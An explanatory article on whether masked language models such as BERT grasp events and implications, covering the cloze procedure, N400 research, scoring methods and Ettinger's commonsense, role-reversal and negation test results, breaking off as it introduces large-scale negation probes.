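# Do masked language models understand the events they complete? Fill-in-the-blank tests of commonsense and pragmatic inference

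## How the fill-in-the-blank test works, for people and for models

A masked language model is a computer program that restores hidden words in a text from the words on both sides of the gap. The best known is BERT, which researchers at Google introduced in 2018. RoBERTa and ALBERT came later and work in much the same way. These programs are trained to fill gaps, so a researcher can test one without further training by giving it a sentence with a blank and looking at the words it ranks highest. Since 2019, linguists and computer scientists have used such tests to study whether the models know how everyday events go and what speakers imply.

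In one test item, a man complains that after a woman kissed him, he could not get the red color off his face. In the next sentence, he asks her to stop wearing that ___. Most people write "lipstick". The second sentence alone would also allow "hat" or "watch", so a reader has to work out that the kiss left the red mark, that lipstick leaves such marks, and that the man's request is about his complaint. *What BERT Is Not* (Ettinger, 2020) gives BERT this item, which comes from an experiment on human readers. The paper calls the knowledge about kisses and red marks commonsense, and the step that connects the request to the complaint pragmatic. In other items, the right ending depends on who does what to whom. For example, "served" is a good ending for "which customer the waitress had" but a poor one for "which waitress the customer had", although both phrases use the same words.

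Here, "understanding an event" means only using who did what to whom, why, and what usually follows to constrain the missing word. A model can do this without picturing the scene or having any experience of kisses. Producing the right word is not enough to show understanding, because a model could choose "lipstick" merely because "kissed", "red" and "wearing" often appear near it, regardless of how the sentence combines them. Much of the work in designing these tests goes into distinguishing this kind of word association from understanding.

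### Taylor's cloze procedure

In 1953 Wilson Taylor proposed measuring how readable a piece of prose is by deleting some of its words, asking readers to fill the gaps, and counting how often they succeed. He called this the cloze procedure, after "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to complete a familiar but broken pattern, such as a circle with a piece missing. Taylor chose the deletions mechanically. Matuschak, in his notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure" (1953), stresses how this differs from the school exercise, where the examiner picks each blank to check a particular piece of knowledge. Most of the tests that researchers give to BERT are still called cloze tests, but their blanks are picked by hand, as in the school exercise.

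Three years later, Taylor (1956) reported in *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"* that the method also worked in Korean and with speech. Taylor also found that it picked up differences between people in comprehension, intelligence and knowledge, so it could be used to measure readers as well as texts.

Psychologists then turned the answers into a number. The cloze probability of a word $w$ in a context $c$ is the share of people who fill the blank with that word:

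$$\text{cloze}(w, c) = \frac{\text{number of people who give } w}{\text{number of people asked}}$$

*The Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* (Sterner, Stadler and Knolle, 2026), one of several published sets of completion norms, contains answers to 619 German sentence beginnings. Of 205 people who completed "After gardening, she thoroughly washed her ___", 190 wrote "hands", so "hands" has a cloze probability of .927. For "The little spider hid under the ___", the most common answer was "bed", given by 46 of 200 people (.23), followed by "table" and "couch". Psycholinguists call the gardening sentence highly constraining and the spider sentence weakly constraining. In practice, the denominator is the number of usable answers. Sterner and colleagues excluded empty and ungrammatical responses, and counted "street" and "streets" as one word.

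The word most people give may not be the word the author wrote. Matsumori, Okuoka and colleagues (2022), in *Mask and Cloze*, hid one content word in each of 40 sentences from American texts and asked 40 native speakers to fill them in. On average, participants gave the original word 40.6% of the time, and the highest score was 55%. One sentence was about trying to ___ a turn on a motorcycle. The author had written "negotiate", which a tenth of the participants gave, while the typical answer was "make". Nobody would say that those who wrote "make" misunderstood the sentence. Ettinger therefore counts the most frequent human answer as correct in most of her tests.

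People choose cloze answers deliberately, whereas a second measure of expectation, the N400, comes from the brain's immediate response to a word. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears, and the peak is larger when the word fits its context less well. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) recount in *Strong Prediction* that the first report compared sentences like "He takes his coffee with cream and sugar" with the same sentence ending in "dog". Nearly every word produces some N400, and its size usually follows cloze probability closely, with correlations of around −.9 in some studies. But when people expect "tea", the wrong word "coffee" produces a smaller N400 than the wrong word "dog", even if nobody would offer either as a completion. So the early response seems partly to reflect relatedness in meaning, which people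 override when they give a considered answer. Researchers still dispute what process the N400 reflects, as Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*. Ettinger drew her items from experiments in which the N400 and the cloze answers disagree, reasoning that a model that relies on loose relatedness should fail on them.

### How BERT learns to fill a blank

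In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) cite Taylor's procedure as the inspiration for their training method. They started with about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia and split the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several.

The training procedure randomly selects 15% of the tokens in each stretch of text as targets. It replaces 80% of the targets with a special mask token that marks a blank, swaps 10% for random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The network then computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary at each target position. If the original token was $w$ and the network gave it probability $p(w)$, the penalty is $-\log p(w)$, and training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce this penalty. A probability of .5 gives a penalty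 of 0.69, and a probability of .01 gives 4.6. BERT's designers included the random and unchanged tokens because they meant BERT to be trained further on other tasks, such as question answering, in which the mask token never appears.

A masked model can use the words on both sides of the gap because the target word is hidden. A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, so the answer is never part of the input for that prediction. If a network with many layers used context from both directions on unmasked text, information about each word could reach that word's own position through its neighbors, and the task would be trivial. Trott and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of model with "She used a spoon to stir the tea" and "She used a spoon to slice the onion". A left-to-right model gives "spoon" the same probability in both sentences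 because the words before it are the same, while a masked model can give it a lower probability in the second.

BERT also trains on a second task, next-sentence prediction, in which it classifies whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text. In half the pairs, the second passage is instead drawn at random from the corpus. Devlin and colleagues report 97% to 98% accuracy. A random passage is usually about something else, so BERT can probably do well by matching topics. That would not help with the lipstick item, where the answer depends on how one sentence bears on the next, because the man's complaint and his request share a topic whichever garment or cosmetic fills the blank.

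Devlin and colleagues released BERT in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million. Most of the early studies tested one or both.

### Putting the question to the model

To run a cloze test on BERT, the researcher writes the sentence with the mask token in place of the missing word. The network produces a raw score $z_w$ for each vocabulary entry $w$ at that position. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

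$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $V$ is the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. Sorting the entries by probability gives the model's ranked list of completions. A large part of the method's appeal is that the model gets no further training, so it cannot have learned its answers by practicing on the test's format.

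Ettinger put a period and an end-of-sentence token after each blank. Without them, BERT might reasonably fill the blank with the first word of a longer phrase, such as "bright" in "stop wearing that bright red lipstick", and be wrongly marked as incorrect. She also put every blank at the end of its sentence. All the information except the period therefore comes before the blank, so a left-to-right model could take the same test.

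The model's output differs from a table of cloze probabilities, though the two look alike. Each person in a cloze task gives one answer, so with 100 people the smallest share above zero is .01, and a reasonable word that nobody wrote scores 0. The softmax gives each of the 30,000 entries a probability above zero. Ettinger warns that the values are not directly comparable but still compares them loosely, on the grounds that cloze probability is the best available indication of how far a context narrows people's expectations.

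### Why the answer has to be a single vocabulary item

A mask token stands for exactly one entry in the model's vocabulary. Suppose the expected word is "stethoscope" and the vocabulary contains it only as three pieces. With one mask token in the blank, the model cannot produce the word, so it would fail the item no matter how much text about doctors it was trained on.

Using three mask tokens reveals the length of the answer. It also produces three separate probabilities, each computed while the other two pieces are hidden, and there is no agreed way to merge them into one that can be compared with the probability of a one-piece rival such as "watch". *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (2023) tried averaging the pieces' probabilities, taking the highest, and keeping only the first. Keeping the first worked clearly better than taking the highest. In "volleyball player" and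 "golf player", for example, the shared piece "player" can have the highest probability even though it doesn't identify the sport.

The models are also bad at this kind of blank. *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?* (2019) hid all the pieces of a word at once and had the model, a version of BERT for many languages, restore them together. It did well on function words like "the" and "of", and produced nothing reasonable for content words made of long strings of pieces. Left-to-right models avoid the problem. Michaelov and Bergen (2024), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, chose them partly for this reason: the probability of the first piece, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, is a proper probability for the whole word. (For whole sentences, researchers get a score out of masked models by masking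 the words in turn and adding up the log-probabilities, a method called pseudo-log-likelihood.)

The usual solution is to drop items whose expected word is not a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Ettinger, testing BERT, dropped six of the 40 contexts in the lipstick set and 32 of the 120 sentences in the waitress set for this reason. This avoids distorting the scores, but single entries tend to be common words, so the remaining items may well be easier than the original set. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) accepts this and treats single-token answers as a best case, arguing that a system that cannot produce one word properly should not be trusted with longer text.

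### Scoring the answers

There are several ways to decide from a ranked list whether the model got an item right, and they can give different results for the same list. For the lipstick sentence, suppose the model gives these invented probabilities: "dress" .20, "shirt" .12, "hat" .08, "lipstick" .05, "mascara" .03 and "bracelet" .01, with the rest spread over thousands of other words, none above .01. The expected word is "lipstick", and the experimenters' two bad completions are "mascara" and "bracelet".

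| Measure | The item counts as right if | Score from guessing | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | the expected word ranks first | about 1 in 30,000 | wrong: "dress" ranks first |
| Top-5 accuracy | the expected word is among the first five | about 1 in 6,000 | right: it ranks fourth |
| Preference accuracy, one rival | the expected word is more probable than the rival | 50% | right: .05 against .03 |
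| Preference accuracy, two rivals | the expected word is more probable than both | 33% | right |
| Preference with a minimum margin of .01 | the expected word leads by more than .01 | depends on how the guesser spreads its probabilities | right: a lead of .02 |

Top-k accuracy, with k usually 1 or 5, is strict because it counts a sensible synonym as an error, just as Taylor's method would have done with "make a turn". The preference measures are lenient because the expected word only needs a higher probability than its rival. In the invented case, the model passes with .05 against .03, a difference of .02. The difference is much larger in the human data behind this set, where expected words have an average cloze probability of .74 and rivals from the same category, like "mascara", have an average of .004, a difference of about .7.

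Ettinger introduced the margin of .01 to exclude preferences too slight to mean much, and called it very generous given the human gap. But if a model gives "lipstick" .0005 and "mascara" .00003, it fails even though the good word is more than sixteen times as probable, because both probabilities are below .01. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a test of grammar in many languages, records the difference between the two log-probabilities, which depends on the ratio of the probabilities. By that measure, the sixteenfold lead scores 2.8, while the lead of .05 over .03, which passes Ettinger's test, scores 0.5. The ratio doesn't show whether both words are very improbable.

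A preference test also doesn't show which word the model ranks first overall. "Dress" could have had a probability of .90 and the result would have been the same, as long as "lipstick" stayed ahead of the two words it was compared with. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) showed with translation models that preferences between hand-written alternatives can be a poor guide to what a model would write unprompted. Beating the guessing rate is also easy. On *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual set of sentence pairs about words like "any" and "ever", simple programs that only count sequences of up to five words averaged 63.2%, where guessing gives 50%.

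Pair accuracy gives a model no credit for always favoring the same word. It counts a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, as correct only when the model is right on both. For example, the answer to "The dog chased the cat, so the ___ ran away" is "cat", and the answer to "The cat chased the dog, so the ___ ran away" is "dog". A model that always favors "cat" is right only on the first sentence, so its preference accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is 0%. A model that guesses at random between the two words for each sentence has a ½ × ½ = 25% chance of getting both right.

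A published preference accuracy therefore does not determine the pair accuracy. If a model is right on a share $a$ of all the sentences, it is right on both members of at most $a$ of the pairs and at least $2a - 1$ of them (or none, if $a$ is below one half). For example, a preference accuracy of 75% is compatible with a pair accuracy anywhere from 50%, if the model gets one sentence wrong in half of the pairs, to 75%, if it gets both sentences wrong in a quarter of them.

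## Sentences borrowed from experiments on human readers

Ettinger took the lipstick and waitress sentences from experiments on human readers. In those experiments, people's N400 responses showed little or no effect of some information that people use when they fill in the blank without time pressure. In the waitress sentences, for example, the N400 doesn't reflect who serves whom.

Ettinger wanted sentences in which the right word depends on one known kind of information, and psycholinguists had already written and tested such sentences. She took people's unhurried cloze answers as the standard, though she was not asking whether BERT processes language the way people do. In a later talk, *“Understanding” and prediction* (2022), she adds that the N400 provides a second comparison, with "a more heuristic human response". A model that doesn't match the cloze answers may therefore still resemble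 people's first, quick reaction.

"What BERT Is Not" (Ettinger, 2020) introduces three test sets. CPRAG-102 tests commonsense and pragmatic inference, ROLE-88 tests knowledge of who does what to whom, and NEG-136 tests the effect of "not".

### Two-sentence contexts with tempting wrong endings

CPRAG-102 comes from a 1999 experiment by Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas. Their participants read short passages with three possible endings. In one, a man catches a pass, scores another touchdown, and enjoys nothing more than a good game of "football" (the expected word), "baseball" (same category) or "monopoly" (different category). In a cloze task, almost nobody writes either of the unexpected words. But when the passage pointed strongly to one ending, words like "baseball" produced a smaller N400 than words like "monopoly".

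Federmeier and Kutas attributed this to prediction. On their account, the passage makes readers expect "football", which activates features that football shares with baseball, and "baseball" benefits. Ettinger, Feldman and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling N400 amplitude using vector space models of word representation*, tried a simpler explanation, that the words of the passage are themselves related to "baseball". They represented each word as a vector, a list of 100 numbers, which a program had learned from about 2 billion words of web text. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. For each passage they averaged the vectors of up to four informative words to get a context vector $C$, and measured how closely it pointed in the same direction as the vector $w$ of each ending:

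$$\cos(C, w) = \frac{C \cdot w}{\lVert C \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

An average contains no information about word order or who did what. In the strongly constraining passages, it still reproduced the N400 pattern, with the expected words closest to the context, the same-category words next, and the different-category words farthest away. In one version of the simulation, the researchers chose the context words for their closeness to the expected ending, which favors that ending. But the same ordering appeared when they chose the rarest words in the passage instead.

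The simulation is directly relevant to BERT's scores because the contexts in CPRAG-102 come from the same 40 passages. A program could favor "football" over "baseball" by adding up the associations of "pass" and "touchdown", without representing what happened on the field. The simulation's results are averages over passages, so we can't tell how many single items such a program would get right. Still, scoring above 33%, the rate for guessing between the right word and two rivals, isn't enough to show that a model has made an inference.

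Dropping the passages whose expected word BERT cannot produce left Ettinger with 34 contexts, and the three endings of each make up the 102 items. She also replaced a couple of wrong endings with others from the same category that BERT's vocabulary contains. (The original rivals of "lipstick" were "mascara" and "earring", where CPRAG-102 has "mascara" and "bracelet".)

To complete the lipstick item, a reader must use common sense to infer that lipstick left the red mark, and pragmatic inference to connect the man's request to his complaint. Without that connection, the reader would have no reason to rule out "bracelet", since people ask each other to stop wearing many things. A reader who made the connection but didn't know which cosmetic leaves red marks after a kiss might choose "mascara".

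In another item, the speaker's mother isn't eating her soup at a dinner party, and the speaker notices that she doesn't have a ___. The missing word is "spoon." "Bowl" is closely associated with soup, but a person with soup in front of her presumably has a bowl already.

Ettinger points to two features that make the set harder than an ordinary last-word test. The second sentence is generic, so it doesn't identify the answer on its own. The expected word also never occurs earlier in the context, so a model can't succeed by copying it. In LAMBADA, an earlier last-word test, the answer appears earlier in the passage more than 80% of the time.

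### BERT's scores on CPRAG-102

The percentages in the table are Ettinger's, and the counts follow from the 34 contexts.

| Result | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Expected word ranks first | 23.5% (8 contexts) | 35.3% (12) |
| Expected word is among the first five | 52.9% (18) | 52.9% (18) |
| Expected word is more probable than both wrong endings | 73.5% (25) | 79.4% (27) |
| The same, by more than .01 | 44.1% (15) | 58.8% (20) |

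The expected words have an average cloze probability of .74, meaning that a person picked at random would give the expected word about 74% of the time. The comparable figure for BERT is in the first row, which also allows only one answer. By that measure, BERT-large does about half as well as an ordinary reader.

Some of the margins behind the much better preference scores are tiny. BERT-base favors the expected word by .01 or less in 10 of the 25 contexts where it favors that word, as does BERT-large in 7 of its 27. In people's answers, the average gap between the expected word and its rivals is about .74. Ettinger concludes that BERT can usually tell the good ending from the bad ones but is far less sensitive to the difference than people are. The top-5 result supports this conclusion without relying on margins, since BERT-large's first five words don't include the expected one in 16 of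 the 34 contexts.

### Shuffling and cutting the contexts

BERT could have got some of these items right from single words, since "checkmate" suggests chess whatever the rest of the sentence contains. Ettinger therefore altered the contexts in two ways and tested the models again. She shuffled the words of the opening sentence, repeating this 100 times because different orders give different results. Separately, she cut the second sentence down to the two words before the blank, so that the man's request became just "wearing that ___". A third test combined both changes.

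| Expected word among the first five | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Intact context | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| First sentence shuffled | 36.1% | 39.2% |
| Second sentence cut to two words | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| Both | 22.1% | 21.3% |

Every change to the input lowered the scores, so both models normally use the word order of the first sentence and the more distant words of the second. Top-1 accuracy fell more for BERT-large, from 35.3% to 17.4% after shuffling the first sentence and to 17.6% after cutting the second. Each change removed information that about half of its correct top answers depended on.

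The other results in the table are less favorable to the model. BERT-large ranked the expected word among its top five predictions for 18 intact contexts, and for about 13 on average after shuffling. When the contexts were both shuffled and truncated, it still did so for about 7, although it then had only a jumble of words followed by a two-word fragment. Ettinger found that many of the surviving items contain a distinctive word, such as "checkmate" for chess, "touchdown" for football or "stone-washed" for jeans.

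Shuffled text is unlike anything in BERT's training data, so some of the loss from shuffling may come from the input being strange in general. A person could often work out what a jumbled sentence about a pass and a touchdown meant, so the model doesn't necessarily solve the items that survive shuffling by association alone. But those items are largely the ones with a giveaway word rather than a random mix, so I think association better explains them.

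Three items that BERT-large missed show more clearly what goes wrong. In one, Pablo wants to cut some lumber for shelves and asks his neighbor whether he can borrow her ___. BERT-large's top five predictions are "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". In another, snow has trapped the family's car, and when Albert wakes up his father hands him a ___. The model ranks "note", "letter", "gun", "blanket" and "newspaper" highest. In the third, a girl at the zoo asks whether somebody painted the black and white stripes on an animal, and the speaker explains that they are natural features of a ___. The top five predictions are "cat", "person", "human", "bird" and "species".

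Nearly all of these words fit the second sentence on its own, since people borrow cars and fathers hand their sons letters. The first sentence hardly affected the lists, apart from an animal theme in the zoo item. Ettinger interprets this as a failure of the inference that the set is meant to test. However, the zoo item doesn't show whether BERT-large lacks the fact that zebras have black and white stripes or learned it and didn't use it to fill this blank. Asking directly for the name of a striped animal would help to separate the two possibilities, but CPRAG-102 has no such control items.

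### Who served whom

The sentences in ROLE-88 come from an experiment on how readers predict verbs. Chow, Momma and colleagues (2016) describe its main result in *Prediction as memory retrieval*. Swapping "customer" and "waitress" before "served" changed the verb's cloze probability a great deal but did not change the N400. The experimenters also tried replacing a single noun, comparing "which tenant the landlord had evicted" with "which realtor the landlord had evicted". This changed cloze probability by the same amount and also changed the N400.

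So the response at the verb depends first on which people are involved, and only later on their roles. Chow and colleagues call this a "bag-of-arguments" mechanism, where arguments are the nouns that name a verb's participants. Readers first retrieve events that involve a waitress and a customer, in either role, and take the roles into account a little later. The researchers compare the delay to arithmetic, where 37 × 54 takes longer to work out than 2000 − 2, although both equal 1998.

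The N400 becomes sensitive to the roles when readers have a little more time before the verb. In Mandarin, experimenters added that time by putting a phrase such as "yesterday afternoon" between the nouns and the verb. Nakamura, Momma and colleagues (2024), in *Task and Timing Effects in Argument Role Sensitivity*, got the same result in Japanese by lengthening the pause before the verb in two-word sentences in which, for example, a bee stings or is stung. People who had to produce a verb themselves, under matched time limits, also took the roles into account. Nakamura and colleagues stress that participants in most of these studies reliably judge the reversed sentences implausible. They understand the sentence even when their N400 doesn't reflect it, which is why Ettinger judges BERT against the cloze answers.

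ROLE-88 contains 88 sentences in 44 pairs. A model has to work out from the grammar who does the action and who undergoes it, and then use event knowledge to find a verb that suits them in those roles. The preference test compares the probability of one verb in two contexts, whereas the test in CPRAG-102 compares three words in one context. A common verb like "taken" therefore has no advantage in ROLE-88, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

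| Result | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| People's most frequent answer ranks first | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| It is among the first five | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| The verb is more probable in the right noun order | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| The same, by more than .01 | 31.8% | 43.2% |

BERT-large gives the verb a higher probability in the right order in most cases, but half of those differences are .01 or smaller. In the human data, the average difference is .233. Requiring a margin is harsher here than in CPRAG-102, because many verbs could follow "had" and even a good one may have a low probability in both orders.

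People also agree less on how to complete these sentences, which makes top-k accuracy hard to interpret. Ettinger sorted them by the cloze probability of the most frequent human answer. The group sizes below follow from her percentages.

| Cloze probability of the most frequent answer | Sentences | BERT-base, first five | BERT-large, first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to .17 | 25 | 24.0% | 28.0% |
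| above .17, up to .23 | 23 | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| above .23, up to .33 | 23 | 21.7% | 39.1% |
| above .33, up to .77 | 17 | 41.1% | 52.9% |

Even if every sentence had the highest value these limits allow for its group, a person picked at random would give the most frequent answer only about 34% of the time. BERT-large's 13.6% is well below that, but the gap is much smaller than it would be if people scored near 100%. In the group where people agree most, BERT-large's top five predictions include their favorite verb for 52.9% of sentences, the same share as in CPRAG-102. Ettinger reasonably reads that figure as leaving substantial room for improvement. The match with CPRAG-102 also means that much of the difference between the two test sets could come from how predictable the sentences are, rather than from any special difficulty with roles.

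### Taking the nouns away

To find out which nouns the models rely on, Ettinger replaced nouns with words that carry almost no information. Replacing the undergoer changed "which customer the waitress had" to "which one the waitress had", replacing the doer changed it to "which customer the other had", and replacing both changed it to "which one the other had".

| Most frequent answer among the first five | BERT-base | BERT-large |
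|---|---|---|
| Both nouns present | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| Undergoer replaced | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| Doer replaced | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Both replaced | 18.2% | 14.8% |

BERT-base gets only one fewer of the 88 sentences right without the undergoer, and four fewer without the doer. Ettinger infers that it mostly uses one noun or the other and depends little on how they combine. BERT-large loses about half of its correct answers when either noun is missing, so it seems to use both.

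The last row is a baseline. Removing both nouns makes the two sentences in a pair identical, so no information about roles is left. Both models still produce some of the correct answers, presumably from the verbs that often follow "had" and from the opening words, since "the restaurant owner forgot" already suggests a restaurant. BERT-base has 16 successes, compared with 24 on the original sentences, though the 16 are not necessarily among those 24.

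The noun-removal test shows that BERT-large uses both nouns, but not that it uses their roles. A model that treated the nouns as an unordered bag of arguments would also do worse if one were removed. Only the comparison between the two noun orders can show whether BERT-large's predictions depend on who does what.

### One verb at the top of both lists

The waitress pair shows how much the measures can differ. Both models correctly rank "served" first after "which customer the waitress had". They also rank it first after "which waitress the customer had", although customers seldom serve waitresses, so BERT appears insensitive to the swap when measured by its first choice.

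BERT's probabilities do change when the order is reversed. In BERT-large, the probability of "served" is .6 higher in the right order than in the reversed one, and in BERT-base it is .37 higher. Both differences exceed the human average of .233. "Served" can still rank first in both orders, because a word can lose most of its probability and remain more probable than any other. In BERT-large, "served" must have a probability of at least .6 in the right order and at most .4 in the reversed one, and .4 is easily enough to rank first when thousands of words share the rest.

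BERT-large's lower-ranked predictions also change when the order is reversed. In the right order, the words ranked below "served" are "been", "delivered", "mentioned" and "brought". In the reversed order, the words ranked second to fifth are "chosen", "called", "ordered" and "been". A customer can choose a waitress or call her over, so two of the top five words suit the new roles well.

A second pair involves a camper, a girl and a bear. For "which girl the bear had", BERT-large predicts "attacked", "killed", "eaten", "taken" and "targeted". Of these words, it predicts only "taken" for the reversed "which bear the girl had". BERT-base predicts "killed" and "bitten" in both orders. Some of the new predictions for the reversed order don't fit the grammar, such as "fallen" from BERT-base and "entered" from BERT-large.

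People sometimes make the same mistake as a model that puts "served" first in the reversed sentence. Burnsky and Staub, in *Cloze completions reveal misinterpretation of noncanonical sentences*, asked 120 people to complete 66 sentences, some of them adapted from the set that ROLE-88 uses. The fragment stayed on the screen while they typed. The more often people gave the natural verb in the normal order, such as "eaten" for "which fish the shark had", the more often they also gave it in the reversed order, "which shark the fish had". Replacing a noun removed this relationship.

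A fish can eat a shark, so those answers might have been deliberate. In a second experiment, Burnsky and Staub used sentences such as "which student the pencil had", where "sharpened" makes no sense. People gave these role-reversed verbs even more often, and the researchers estimate that readers may reverse the roles more than 40% of the time in such sentences. The human answers used as the standard for ROLE-88 therefore probably contain some role reversals. On average they still clearly distinguish the two orders, but a model that occasionally ranks the wrong verb first is making a mistake that people also make.

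### Weak event knowledge or blindness to word order?

BERT usually gives the verb people choose most often a higher probability in the right word order, but it seldom ranks that verb first. Ettinger attributes the low accuracy to "a weakness in event knowledge or understanding of semantic role implications" rather than an inability to tell the orders apart. Semantic roles specify who performs an action and who undergoes it.

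The first half of the inference is sound. A model that ignored word order would not systematically favor the right version, so it should score about 50%, and BERT-large scores 86.4%. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) provides independent evidence. The researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, to tell subjects from objects using only the numbers that BERT-base computes for a noun at a given layer. Then they tested it on sentences with the nouns swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef". In the early layers, the numbers mostly reflected what kind of noun it was. In the later layers, the probe classified the nouns correctly in both the normal and the swapped sentences. When the researchers moved words by up to two places, the probe's accuracy on nouns in untypical roles fell to chance, so information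 about roughly which noun came earlier was not enough.

A probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to fill a blank. A model could also pass the preference test without assigning roles. The words just before the blank are "the waitress had" in the right order and "the customer had" in the reversed order. A model that linked verbs mainly to the nearest noun would favor "served" in the right order, since waitresses serve more than customers do. It would be sensitive to word order without identifying who was served. The noun-removal results make this unlikely to be the full explanation for BERT-large, whose accuracy also depends on the farther noun, but it remains possible for BERT-base.

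The second half of the inference joins two different weaknesses with an "or". BERT might know too little about what waitresses and customers do, or it might know this and fail to adjust for their roles. Comparing a swap with a replacement helps to separate them, because a model with poor event knowledge should struggle with both. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, made this comparison with the original experiment's sentences, on BERT and other models. They measured how much the verb $v$ gains from the good context:

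$$\text{effect} = \log_2 \frac{P(v \mid \text{good context})}{P(v \mid \text{bad context})}$$

An effect of 1 means the verb is twice as probable in the good context. Because the effect is a ratio, it avoids the .01 margin's bias against improbable verbs.

Replacing a noun had a larger effect than swapping two. The models' predictions thus depend more on the fact that landlords evict tenants than on which of two people did the evicting. This fits the second of Ettinger's two explanations better than the first. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on particular words than on sentence structure, since a swap is the only change that keeps all the same words. They also note that Li and colleagues (2021) found no sensitivity to the reversals when scoring whole sentences from ROLE-88 at each layer, so even the positive result depends on how it is measured.

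*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) finds a similar imbalance inside language models. Their attention heads, the components that pass information between words, contain information about who acts and who is acted on. But this information has a relatively weak influence on the hidden units, whose activity researchers usually treat as the model's representation of a sentence. If BERT works the same way, its attention heads could carry information about the swap while the model still ranks "served" first.

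Low accuracy on ROLE-88 is also weaker evidence of missing event knowledge than it first appears, because people often disagree about the verb. Some errors, such as "fallen" and "entered", seem to occur because BERT failed to track the sentence's grammar, before event knowledge could matter. A reader who remembers that "which bear" is the undergoer knows that the verb needs an object, whatever they believe about girls and bears.

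## Contexts changed by "not" or by a misleading word

Adding "not" to "A robin is a bird" makes the sentence false but leaves the association between robins and birds intact. A model that fills blanks by association should therefore still choose "bird", while one that uses the sentence's meaning should choose something else. Researchers also do the opposite, adding a word that shouldn't change the answer. For example, "Birds can ___" should still be completed with "fly" when "Talk?" comes before it.

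### A robin is not a tree

In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (1983), Fischler, Bloom and colleagues showed people sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" one part at a time and asked whether each sentence was true. Without "not", the false ending "vehicle" produced a more negative brain response than the true ending "bird", at about the time of the N400. With "not", "vehicle" still produced the more negative response, although it now made the sentence true. The researchers concluded that the response reflects a mismatch between "sparrow" and "vehicle", and that readers first understand "a sparrow is a vehicle" and only then deny it.

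Ettinger used the nouns from this experiment to build the simple part of NEG-136, her negation test. This part has 72 items, which pair each of 18 nouns with a matching and a mismatching category, such as "bird" and "tree" for "robin", both with and without "not". Almost anything can follow "A robin is not a", so she computed top-k accuracy only for the affirmative sentences. For the negative ones, she checked whether the true ending was more probable than the false one.

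Both sizes of BERT can match nouns to their categories. The right category is among their five most probable words in all 18 affirmative sentences, and BERT-large ranks it first in 8. In the other 10, BERT-large's top word repeats the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but uninformative. Both models also give the true category a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative sentence.

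In the negative sentences, the models' pair accuracy is 0%, far below the guessing rate, because they consistently favor the category that would be right without "not". The word does have some effect on lower-ranked predictions. For "A robin is a", BERT-large's top five predictions are "bird", "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon", and for "A robin is not a" they are "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly". "Penguin" would be a good answer, but the model ranks two false ones above it.

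### Negative sentences that people might say

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the 1983 result came from odd sentences. People normally use "not" to reject something that might plausibly have been true, as in "A whale is not a fish", so they have little reason to say that a robin is not a tree. The researchers had students rate a large set of sentences for truth and naturalness. Negative sentences like "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" averaged 3.90 out of 5 for naturalness, and ones like "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" averaged 1.93, although the students rated both kinds as true.

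Other participants then read the sentences while the researchers recorded their N400s. In the natural negative sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, just as they do without "not". In the unnatural negative sentences, true and false words produced similar responses. So even people's quick response can take "not" into account when the negative sentence is natural.

Ettinger added 16 of these contexts to NEG-136, which gave her 64 more items. Her percentages imply eight contexts of each kind.

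| True ending more probable than false | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, affirmative | 62.5% | 75% |
| Natural, negative | 87.5% | 100% |
| Less natural, affirmative | 75% | 75% |
| Less natural, negative | 0% | 0% |

Ettinger thinks BERT has learned how the natural statements usually continue because statements like them are more frequent in its training text. She doubts that naturalness itself makes the difference. BERT could learn these continuations without learning that "not" reverses the truth of a sentence. BERT-large's predictions support her explanation. Its top five words after "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very" include both "easy" and "difficult", and its predictions for a fast food dinner on a first date include "romantic" with or without "not".

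She did not count such statements in the training text, so the explanation remains a conjecture. There are eight contexts of each kind, so a single context changes a score by 12.5 points. But both models do better on the natural sentences with "not" than on the same sentences without it. Familiar phrases could produce that pattern, whereas a model that understood negation should do at least as well on the affirmative versions.

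### Thousands of negated facts

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested negation on a much larger scale. They added "not" or a similar word to sentences from LAMA, a collection of facts written as sentences with blanks, producing 42,867 negated sentences. Then they compared each model's completions of the original and negated versions.

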